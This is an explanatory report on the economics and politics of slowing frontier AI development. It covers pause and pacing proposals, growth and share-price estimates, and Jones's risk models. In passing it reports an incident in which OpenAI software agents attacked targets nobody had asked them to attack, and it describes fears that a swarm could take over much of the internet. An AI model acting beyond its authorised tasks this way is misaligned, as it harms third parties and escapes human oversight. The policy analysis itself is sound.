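# Would governments accept a temporary economic slowdown to make AI safe?

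## What slowing AI for safety would mean, and how its cost is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors, which a small number of companies do. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some of the companies' own leaders have called for governments to slow or stop this work until safety measures catch up. AI investment now supports part of US economic growth and much of the stock market, so a government that agreed would accept an economic loss today to reduce a danger whose size nobody knows. Governments have faced similar choices in epidemics and after plane crashes and nuclear accidents, and their record is the main evidence on what they would do about AI.

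Calls to slow AI have changed since 2023, when thousands of scientists and business people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog survey of a debate held later that year, reports that the organisers could find nobody to argue for a plain six-month pause. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so companies could leap ahead when it ended (an effect known as compute overhang), and China could use the time to catch up. Other participants preferred a pause timed for just before AI became dangerous, or one that lasted until a regulator existed. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development.

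### The risks, and what time would buy

The gravest danger that concerns advocates of slowing AI is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Two developments in 2026 alarmed him. AI systems had begun to speed up the research used to build their successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident that involved the AI company Hugging Face but hurt no one. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions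 of dollars in damage.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims in the employees' letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. A reader can accept the first two and still question whether more time would help.

Amodei argues that slowing AI development would not have helped in 2023, because that year's models could barely act or deceive and so gave researchers little to study. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

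That depends on how much protection a month of safety research produces, and no one has measured it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around this gap. It uses a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from operating a dangerous model, and it mounts with every month of use. The rest comes from each step up to a stronger model. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds exposure, and it pays only if researchers use those months to make every later model safer. In one of Gan's scenarios, restrictions that delay development by a year *raise* the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when safety research achieves nothing. (A percentage point is the unit for changes in a rate: a move from 75 to 80 percent is five points.)

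The starting probability is also disputed, and the estimates here are all judgments. Gan's figure for full-speed development, 75 percent, comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent.

### Four ways to slow down

A pause temporarily halts the development of AI above some level of capability or computing power. Pacing slows that development without stopping it. A moratorium officially suspends an activity for a set time or until its conditions are met. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows how pacing would work, and sorts the proposals into limits on inputs, safety standards that a company must meet before it goes further, and limits on the speed of progress.

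The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (5 August 2026) has the most detailed list of options for slowing AI, though its authors describe the paper as tentative. Most of the options concern compute, meaning the specialised chips used to build and run AI models, along with the data centres and electricity that support them. A company can use compute to serve paying customers, to make its models more capable, or to make them safer.

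| Option | Example setting | What stops or shrinks | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on frontier improvement | All compute serves customers | Training of stronger models and the experiments behind them | Sale of current models; new business uses for them |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research | Capability research, which falls to about 5 percent of compute | Sales, safety research and slow development |
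| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Use of the newest models in the companies' own research | Training, human research and sale of the newest models |
| Cap on assessed risk | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Any work that would take a company over the cap, including the running of a model already in use | Whatever the assessors find safe enough, even rapid progress |

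The pause needs the least preparation, and the AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. A little progress would still be possible, since companies could stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers would go on finding cheaper ways to run the models they have.

Compute floors are hard to enforce because most research improves safety and capability together, and an inspector cannot easily tell one from the other. The Project proposes requiring publication, with auditors checking that a company had released the results and nearly all the code from its safety compute. A company that used this compute to build stronger models would then pay for all the work and give the findings to its competitors. But companies may keep their best methods out of work they must publish, which could make the safety research less relevant.

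The more AI contributes to AI research, the more a lag on research models would slow progress. The Project hopes that sceptics of recursive self-improvement might accept the lag because they would expect it to have little effect. Customers would also get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it.

The Project thinks the risk cap is the best option in principle and the hardest to run. Outside assessors with an employee's access to each company would estimate its risk for the coming period, and the government would enforce a limit. The Project's example limit of 1 percent a month compounds to about 11 percent over a year, and three companies all at the cap would together run a risk of about 30 percent. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Project admits that its figure is enormous, and derives it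 from what it thinks the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China. The scheme also depends on the assessors' opinions. Companies would lobby them, and a hostile government could use them against a firm it disliked.

Positions have changed since August. In November the Project's Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a single limit of 15 percent on the share of compute that goes to capability research, which they roughly estimate would gain a year. By December their colleague Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wanted AI research paused as soon as possible, because he thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but supports legal speed limits. The Institute for Progress would shift resources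 only after automated research crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

The cost of a slowdown depends as much on how long it lasts as on which option a government picks. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If so, the United States could slow down alone for about a year, and a longer slowdown would need an agreement between the two countries.

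None of the four options requires companies to withdraw all of today's AI products, although the risk cap could force them to withdraw a particular model. As 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out, people would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini if work on anything stronger stopped tomorrow. Semafor's opinion column *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (July 2026) argues that current models could support years of innovation and growth, provided that companies keep building data centres.

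Much of the economic argument depends on that proviso. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with an imaginary company that devotes 19 percent of its compute to customers and 64 percent to capability research. After the shift, customers get 51 percent and capability research gets 19. The machines stay in use, but the company must find buyers for more than twice as much service, perhaps at lower prices. In Gan's scenario, customers already get 45 percent at the start, so the adjustment would be far milder. Both splits are illustrations, so neither shows how much business a slowdown would displace.

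### Three losses that are easy to confuse

The "cost" of a slowdown may mean lower investment now, lower share prices, or delayed growth. These losses fall on different people at different times, and adding them together counts some of the money twice.

Capital spending is investment in lasting assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply. It counts towards a country's output in the year it takes place, so its effect on growth depends on how it changes from one year to the next. Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion a year, including $30 billion of data-centre construction, and would grow by 2 percent if construction stayed at that level. If construction instead fell to $20 billion, growth would drop by one percentage point, to 1 percent. The drop would be smaller if some of the money would have bought imported chips. This would be an economic slowdown, which is a fall in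 the growth rate, but output would still rise. A recession is a broad decline in output that lasts for months. The country would be in one if factories, shops and builders all cut back and yearly output shrank from $1,000 billion to $990 billion.

None of the options on the AI Futures Project's list would ban anyone from building a data centre. Investment would fall only if companies and their lenders came to expect less profit from it, and it is unclear whether they would. Gan's model assumes that compute keeps growing under every rule, so its cost figures exclude any loss from lower investment.

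Lower share prices reduce people's wealth, but they don't directly reduce the economy's output. When a company's shares drop by a fifth, it still has its buildings and staff, but investors expect lower profits. The drop harms the rest of the economy partly through the wealth effect, in which households spend less because what they own has lost value. If a family's shares fall from $100,000 to $80,000 and it cuts its yearly spending by three cents for each dollar lost, it spends $600 less a year. Across millions of families, such cuts can lead to job losses. The family may regain some of the $20,000 when the market recovers.

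Delayed growth is the hardest loss to see because it consists of things that have not happened yet, such as the new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour that Fist and Khan mention. If an invention would add $50 billion a year to output and comes a year late, the country loses $50 billion once, and output then returns to the level it would have reached anyway. If AI would instead raise the growth rate from 2 to 3 percent, a year's delay leaves output about 1 percent lower in every later year than it would have been without the delay. Neither figure includes the full loss to patients who die while waiting for a cure.

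The period over which losses are measured can change whether a policy looks acceptable. Gan measures what customers lose when companies divert compute to safety and improvements come later. Under one policy in the model, customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years but only 4.1 percent over five, because full service returns once the dangerous period ends. A government facing an election in two years would therefore judge the policy much more harshly than a planner looking five years ahead.

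Share prices fall partly because investors expect profits to come later, so adding the stock market's loss to the cost of delayed growth counts some of the same money twice.

These losses have to be weighed against the harm that a slowdown might prevent. Economists often compare lives with money by using the value of a statistical life, the total amount that people would give up for risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. The figure comes from choices about small personal risks, so applying it to human extinction takes further assumptions.

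### When a government has accepted the cost

From here on, a government "accepts" an economic loss only if it orders a measure knowing roughly what it will cost, enforces it against those who would rather carry on, and keeps it in place until the safety condition is met, even if the cost rises or an election approaches. A minister's statement that safety comes first does not count as acceptance.

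This definition excludes voluntary restraint by companies. For example, OpenAI held back its largest training run for some weeks in 2026 to tighten security, which 80,000 Hours calls an expensive decision, but no government had ordered it. A government can also keep a measure until its condition is met only if that condition is written down. A simple pause on AI has no such condition, so a government could end it at any time and claim success. A risk cap has a built-in condition, but it is only as reliable as the assessors' estimates.

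The historical cases come from public health, aviation, oil drilling, nuclear power, climate policy and property finance, and the recent ones come from AI policy. They were chosen to include measures that governments kept to the end, cut short or refused. The cases can show the conditions under which governments bore a loss and the point at which they stopped doing so. They are not a random sample, so the share of measures that governments kept to the end is no evidence of how likely a government would be to do the same over AI.

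## What an AI slowdown would cost the economy

Estimates of the share of US growth that comes from AI investment range from about a quarter to nearly half, partly because only some economists subtract imported equipment. After imports are subtracted, data-centre construction matters less to the American economy than the headline figures suggest, and share prices matter more.

### AI's share of US growth

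Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimates that the AI boom contributes 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points of growth. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs* reports that he gave the figure on 12 November 2026 in a discussion with the economists Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein. The bank Barclays has estimated that AI investment supplied about a quarter of US growth over a year, according to Sky News Arabia, which cited The Wall Street Journal. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the US economy to grow by 2.3 percent in 2026. A quarter of that is just under 0.6 percentage points, which is close to Furman's estimate.

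Other estimates are higher. In September 2025, Morgan Stanley's wealth-management arm cited an estimate of roughly one percentage point of growth from spending linked to data centres (Fortune, 2025). The bank ING gave about the same figure for 2025 as a whole. In an economy growing by 2 percent, that would be half of all growth. But ING added that its figure would shrink once imported equipment was subtracted (Republic World, 2025).

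The share also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. Fortune reported Furman's calculation that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been close to zero without data centres, which sounds alarming partly because the rest of the economy was growing so slowly. KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) gives annual growth of 3.4 percent for the third quarter of 2026. Furman's 0.6 to 0.7 points would be about a fifth of that. Percentage points are therefore a safer guide than shares to what a slowdown would cost.

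A country's output includes only what it produces, so spending on imports does not add to it. If a company in Virginia installs $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, US statisticians record $100 million of investment and subtract $100 million of imports. Furman estimates that imports make up about 75 percent of data-centre investment. The IMF also expects the imports needed for AI investment to offset its boost to American growth.

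The table below applies Furman's percentage to a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, where data-centre investment has just doubled from $300 billion to $600 billion a year. The lower rows show three possibilities for the following year.

| Data-centre investment | Change on the year | Effect on growth before imports | Effect after subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to $600 billion | +$300 billion | +1.0 point | +0.25 point |
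| Stays at $600 billion | None | None | None |
| Falls to $400 billion | −$200 billion | −0.67 point | −0.17 point |
| Stops altogether | −$600 billion | −2.0 points | −0.5 point |

If the economy went straight from the boom in the top row to the complete stop in the bottom row, its growth would slow by 0.75 percentage points. A calculation that left out imports would wrongly put the slowdown at three points.

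Furman's two figures are hard to reconcile. If three quarters of the equipment comes from abroad and the boom still adds 0.65 points after imports, data-centre investment must have risen by nearly $800 billion in one year. Yet Bernstein puts the industry's total capital spending since 2024 at just over $1 trillion. So the 0.6 to 0.7 points probably include some imports or count more than data centres, such as software and extra spending by people whose shares have risen. If the figure includes all the imports, construction and equipment contribute less than 0.2 points.

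Even that may overstate the loss from a slowdown. Data centres compete with factories and housing for electricians, power and loans, so if fewer were built, other builders would use some of those resources.

### What forecasters expect if investment falls

The consultancy Capital Economics expects that a pullback from AI would slow the American economy without causing a recession. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates that it would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). His colleague Stephen Brown points out that data centres take a long time to build, so work already under way could continue after companies dropped plans for new ones. Technology firms have also hired few people during the boom, so they would have few to lay off. Brown assumes in his forecast that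 businesses and households keep buying AI services.

Capital Economics already forecasts that AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028. A government that ordered a slowdown in those years would probably get the blame for some losses that would have happened anyway.

In October 2026 the IMF published a harsher scenario, in which AI fails to raise productivity and companies cut their investment sharply. The Straits Times reports that this would directly lower US output by 0.8 percent. Falling share prices, tighter credit and higher bond yields would increase the US loss to 1.8 percent by 2028, so more than half of it would come through financial markets. With these effects included, world output would fall by 1.1 percent.

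These are losses in the level of output, and they build up over time. Spread over two years, a 1.8 percent loss would lower US growth by about 0.9 points a year, from 2.3 percent to about 1.4 percent. The direct part alone would lower growth by 0.4 points a year, close to Shearing's estimate.

*IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports that the IMF's Petya Koeva Brooks thought even this scenario was unlikely to bring growth down to the level of a global recession. In a separate report on financial stability, the Fund nevertheless warned governments against "complacency". In January, the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) had described a milder case in which a moderate fall in AI share prices lowered global growth by 0.4 percent.

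Furman is more confident than the IMF about the United States. According to Sky News Arabia, he thinks a 30 percent fall in share valuations and a complete halt to data-centre construction would not by themselves cause an American recession. He worries more about jobs, because if a recession did come, companies might use it to replace workers with AI, and those jobs might never return. He also admits to a poor record of identifying bubbles, having called Tesla one in 2017.

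Krugman disagrees, writing in his newsletter that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession", probably a worse one than after the 1990s technology boom, and that unemployment would stay high for years. His forecast, based on the long history of burst bubbles, applies only if AI is a bubble, which he leaves open. The damage would have to come mainly from falling share wealth, bad debts and a weak official response, because he suggested in the November discussion that Taiwan and Korea would feel most of the loss of construction. He said that if the bust came within two years, the White House and Congress would be unable to agree on any spending to soften it.

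Furman replies that stock market busts alone have rarely caused recessions. He may well be right, so the risk of a recession depends heavily on how much of the boom runs on borrowed money. Shearing notes that banks' reliance on borrowed money was more central to the housing crisis of the 2000s. But the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh warns that loan losses could reach $2 trillion if borrowing for data centres grows as he expects and the boom then collapses in about two years. A study published by the Brookings Institution found that a growing share of the money comes through joint ventures, private credit funds and separate financing companies. That makes it hard to know who would bear the losses. Shearing's comparison with the 2000s is only mildly reassuring until those debts can be traced.

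The federal government would also enter a slowdown in a weaker fiscal position than it had before the 2008 financial crisis. Debt held by the public was about 35 percent of GDP then and is more than 100 percent now.

### Why Taiwan and South Korea would lose more

Because the United States imports much of its data-centre equipment, other countries would bear much of the loss from a slowdown. Suppose American companies cut data-centre investment by $100 billion. At Furman's percentage, producers in the United States would lose $25 billion in sales, which is less than 0.1 percent of US output, and foreign suppliers would lose $75 billion. If $50 billion of that would have gone to Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies together are about a tenth the size of the American one, they would lose sales worth about 1.7 percent of their combined output. Their output would fall by less than that, because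 their chip makers buy machines and materials from abroad, but the loss as a share of output would still be many times the American one.

Suppliers would struggle to find other customers. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to the IMF figures in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The forecasting firm Oxford Economics found that computers and semiconductors accounted for the entire rise in some Asian economies' exports over three years. South Korean investors are exposed too. On 13 October 2026, the country's main share index fell 5.5 percent during a sell-off of AI-related shares across Asia.

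Malaysia, Thailand and Mexico also supply AI hardware, and the IMF raised its growth forecasts for them and for South Korea because of the AI boom. Most other countries have less to lose from a slowdown. Capital Economics estimates that outside the United States, China and the hardware producers, AI has added only modestly to growth, in some countries as little as 0.1 to 0.2 percent of output.

A slowdown is easier for an American government to accept because much of the lost production would fall on people who can't vote in its elections. Taiwan and South Korea could still object, and the United States would need their chips when the slowdown ended.

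### How an ordered slowdown differs from a market crash

The IMF's scenario and Krugman's both start with investors losing faith in AI because it earns too little. If governments limited frontier development, companies could still earn money from today's models. Brown's condition for avoiding a recession is that demand for AI services stays firm, which is therefore more likely in a slowdown ordered by governments than in a crash.

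Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the lender OakNorth, told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades and the spread of AI on track through 2028, even if politicians restrict new data centres. He saw more risk for projects planned after that.

Current revenue is too small to justify the investment. Bernstein estimates that the industry has just under $300 billion in revenue and would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its past and planned spending, which includes about $6 trillion through 2030. Investors are counting on income from models that do not exist yet, and if a government delays those models, some borrowers will be unable to wait for that income. A company that owes $10 billion at 7 percent interest and receives its income two years late owes about $1.4 billion more. If lenders doubted that it could pay, they might refuse to refinance the loan,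 and other borrowers would then find credit harder to get. An ordered slowdown could therefore set off a crash even if every existing model still worked.

A government can lower that risk by announcing the slowdown in advance, phasing it in, and stating the conditions for ending it, so that lenders can work out how long they have to wait. It can also prepare help for workers and solvent firms. Krugman doubts that Washington could agree on a rescue after a bust, but if the White House and Congress could agree on a law to slow AI, they might also agree on support. However, a government can end its own restrictions by decree, which it cannot do with a crash, so those losing money will press it to lift them.

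The economic cost also depends on the type of restriction. A ban on new data centres stops investment directly but leaves AI companies free to train stronger models on the computers they have, so a country could lose the construction and still get dangerous models. A limit on frontier training restricts those models without directly stopping investment in data centres.

### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

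Peter McCluskey, an investor with about a third of his net worth in the chip maker Micron, has modelled what a pause would do to share prices. He published the results on his blog, Bayesian Investor, because he was concerned about his own investments and wanted to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause.

In McCluskey's scenario, governments decide in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts all data centres above a certain power for two years. Spending on training falls by 90 percent at first, AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would, and other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent as a side effect. Afterwards, regulators allow AI to progress at half its unregulated rate. His middle estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls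 27.8 percent at once and is still down 17.6 percent after a year.

The frontier AI companies lose 69 percent of their value immediately and chip makers 56 percent. The hyperscalers (giant data-centre operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet) lose 34 percent. Companies outside AI fall 12 percent at first but regain almost all of it within a year, and their rebound accounts for more than half of the index's recovery. Lower interest rates would help them. McCluskey expects rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause, compared with 11 percent without any regulation of AI.

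He then changed his assumptions one at a time. The table gives the immediate fall in the S&P 500, in percent.

| Assumption | Setting with the smallest fall | Middle setting | Setting with the largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much economic growth depends on AI | 22.5 | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| How much of AI's value needs new frontier training | 22.2 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| How fast compute would grow given unlimited demand | 24.1 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
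| How strictly governments regulate after the pause | 24.5 | 27.8 | 30.3 |
| Length of the pause (one, two or four years) | 27.5 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| How many easy uses for AI remain | 27.1 | 27.8 | 28.4 |

The fall is 18.9 percent when the top two assumptions are at their mildest and 35.9 percent when they are at their harshest.

In McCluskey's model, the length of the pause hardly matters because almost all the lost revenue comes after it. With a pause, AI revenue falls by only 2 percent in 2028, to $911 billion, and grows by a third in 2029 while the restrictions are still in force. Compared with a world without a pause, the industry loses about $1.8 trillion of revenue over those two years. The gap then widens every year because regulators hold progress to half speed after the pause, and by 2040 it is about $175 trillion a year. The total loss through 2040 is more than $540 trillion, of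 which the two years of the pause account for about 0.3 percent. The model therefore mainly estimates the cost of lasting regulation. McCluskey gives no result for a pause after which development returns to full speed, and even his lightest regulation removes a quarter of later progress.

Those distant revenues depend on the assumption that, without a pause, economic growth would climb to 30 percent a year by 2040, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than three years. AI revenue would reach $200 trillion, more than the world produces today. McCluskey presents the 30 percent mostly as a guess at what investors will believe in 2028, and he thinks growth could be even higher.

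In the IMF's optimistic scenario, by comparison, faster adoption of AI adds a *total* of 0.6 percent to world output by 2029. Economists disagree widely about later decades, and the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) describes estimates of AI's effect on productivity that range from modest to transformative. If investors expected less growth, they would have less to lose from a pause, but they would also expect lower interest rates to begin with, so companies outside AI would gain less from any further fall in rates. McCluskey does not test how much either change would affect his result.

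The model's "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.5 trillion is plainly wrong, because all the companies in the model's index are worth $72 trillion together. That figure is almost exactly 7.5 times the model's estimate of the present value of all lost AI revenue, $111.9 trillion. McCluskey's program seems to have multiplied a total for many years by a ratio meant for a single year's sales. The 27.8 percent figure is probably unaffected, because it comes from separate sector losses that total $20 trillion, but it is too rough to justify the decimal place.

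McCluskey concludes that the losses would create "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", opposed by strong pressure from voters worried about their jobs. His model covers share prices but not how much ordinary people would cut their spending.

### From share prices to household spending

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the wealth effect. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, puts households' shareholdings at about $40 trillion and gives the standard estimate that people change their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they gain or lose. Bernstein, in his newsletter econjared, cites a recent estimate of 2.8 cents.

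If household shares fell by 27.8 percent, as in McCluskey's scenario, households would lose about $11.1 trillion. If they cut annual spending by 2 to 2.8 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, they would spend $222 billion to $311 billion less a year, or 0.7 to 1.0 percent of output in a $30 trillion economy. If prices recovered as he expects, the loss after a year would be about $7 trillion and the cut in spending $141 billion to $197 billion. The actual figures for 2028 could be larger, because share prices rise a good deal before the pause in his scenario.

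The same arithmetic can be used to check Furman's claim that a 30 percent fall in shares and a complete building halt would not cause a recession. The fall in shares would cost households $12 trillion and reduce their spending by $240 billion to $336 billion, or 0.8 to 1.1 percent of output. Going from a construction boom to a complete halt, as in the earlier example, would take another 0.75 points off growth. Growth would then fall from the 2.3 percent that the IMF expects to between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. On these numbers Furman is right, but only narrowly. Some of the cut in spending would fall on imports, and households would probably spread it over more than a year. But laid-off workers would also spend less, and widespread bad loans could eliminate the remaining growth.

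Bivens thinks a loss of about $10 trillion in share values would do much less harm than the crash of 2006 to 2009. The loss would be about half as large relative to the economy. Much of the earlier loss was in housing, and people cut their spending at least twice as much for each dollar they lose on a house as for each dollar they lose on shares.

Wealthy people would lose the most. According to the ING scenario in Republic World, the top fifth of American earners own most of the shares that Americans hold, and their spending has lately kept total consumption growing while poorer households struggled. ING expected that a crash in technology shares and an abrupt fall in AI investment would together be enough to cause a US recession. Many people with modest incomes also own shares through their pension funds, so a government could not count on the losses staying with the rich.

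### The sell-off after the midterm elections

US shares lost more than $2 trillion in value on 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won the midterm elections. KJZZ attributes the fall to fears that the new Congress and state governments would crack down on AI and data centres. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index 5.5 percent, according to NDTV. Among chip makers, Nvidia fell 9.3 percent and AMD 17.3 percent. GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, fell 7.5 percent.

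The $2 trillion fall understates what restrictions on AI would cost shareholders, because investors were pricing only a chance of restrictions. Nobody knows how much the election raised their estimate of that chance. If it rose by 10 percentage points, a $2 trillion fall implies that the restrictions would cost shareholders $20 trillion, which is McCluskey's figure. If it rose by 40 points, they would cost $5 trillion. Investors were also thinking mainly about limits on building data centres, which might do little to slow the training of dangerous models.

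Investors were worried about more than politics. Technology shares had already had a rough year, as investors began to doubt that AI spending would pay off soon, and the October sell-off in Asia came three weeks before the vote. On the day itself, oil rose 2.6 percent amid uncertainty about the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*. AMD fell almost twice as much as Nvidia, which is hard to explain by a policy that would hurt both companies.

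Even if the $2 trillion loss had been permanent and had fallen entirely on American households, they would have cut their spending by only $40 billion to $56 billion a year, less than 0.2 percent of output. AI shares can also fall steeply without government action. When Krugman wrote about the danger of a bust, hyperscaler shares had already fallen 27 percent from their peak, not far below the 34 percent drop McCluskey expects from an international pause.

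## How much economic loss the models say is worth accepting

Most economists who have modelled the choice find that a society should give up a great deal of output to avoid even a small risk of extinction, provided the sacrifice lowers that risk. This conclusion can reverse if AI would also help people live much longer. It also depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and how much safer a slowdown would make it.

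### Jones's rule for when to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a yearly rate *g* but each year has a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. A planner chooses *T*, the number of years to run it. Humanity survives with probability *e^(−δT)*, in which case each person's consumption rises from *c₀* to *c* = *c₀e^(gT)* and stays there. To simplify the algebra, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

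Let *u(c)* be the wellbeing that a person gets from a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. The planner wants to make expected wellbeing as large as possible:

*e^(−δT)* × *u(c₀e^(gT))*

Running the AI a little longer might end the world, which costs δ × *u(c)* on average. It also raises the survivors' consumption by *g* × *c*. If *u′(c)* is the wellbeing that one more dollar brings, the gain is *g* × *c* × *u′(c)*. The planner should carry on while the gain exceeds the cost and stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by δ × *c* × *u′(c)* gives the stopping rule:

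*u(c)* / (*c* × *u′(c)*) = *g* / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from a value of a statistical life of $10 million. A 40-year-old with 40 years left would then value each year at $250,000, about six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

In his main example, AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, so the right side of the rule is 10. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent, while the expected loss from extinction is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, so the planner goes ahead. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner stops when it is worth 10.

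If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right side is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on. The cutoff is 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. If AI brought growth of only 3 percent, a yearly risk above 0.5 percent would be too high. Jones says he made up the 1 and 2 percent figures to illustrate the rule, and the range of expert opinion easily includes both.

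### Why the answer turns cautious as people grow richer

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. Measured against today's consumption, the value of a year of life is then 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level. The planner stops the AI when this value reaches 10, which happens when people are 55 times as rich as now. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. With a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is 67 percent, so the planner would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

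With γ at 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c* and a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. The planner stops at that point, after four and a half years, having taken a 4 percent risk. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having taken a risk of about 2 percent.

The caution at γ = 2 comes from the formula's limit on wellbeing, which is 6 today and can never reach 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better. Jones (2025) illustrates this in his lecture slides by saying that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television, but they do need more years to enjoy what they have.

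The simple model makes AI look too good because it assumes the economy would never grow without AI. In a second version, Jones assumes that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and that the extinction risk occurs only once, at the start. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest one-time extinction risk that would be worth taking, in percent.

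| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 93.4 | 57.2 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

If γ is exactly 1, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

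Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. An extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does, and people in the model don't care whether cancer or AI kills them. With γ at 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from about 5 percent to 29 percent. When Jones gives later years nearly as much weight as the present, the acceptable risk exceeds 90 percent if AI brings both infinite consumption and longer lives. If AI brings only infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls to about 3 percent or less for γ of 2 or 3.

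All these figures compare using AI now with never using it. A temporary slowdown is much easier to justify under Jones's equations, so a planner could reject a permanent ban and still want to wait a year. With γ = 2, growth of 10 percent and an extinction risk of 5 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to 4.9 percent, assuming AI brings only growth. If AI also halves the death rate, the delay has to cut the risk to about 4.4 percent.

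Jones leaves safety research out of this model, though he notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced any further. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, and a planner who agreed would be more cautious than the table suggests.

### What a 1 percent risk of death is worth

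In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He again values a life at $10 million, roughly what US agencies use for safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than America's yearly output of about $85,000 per person, but the money would protect the decades of life that people have left. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output.

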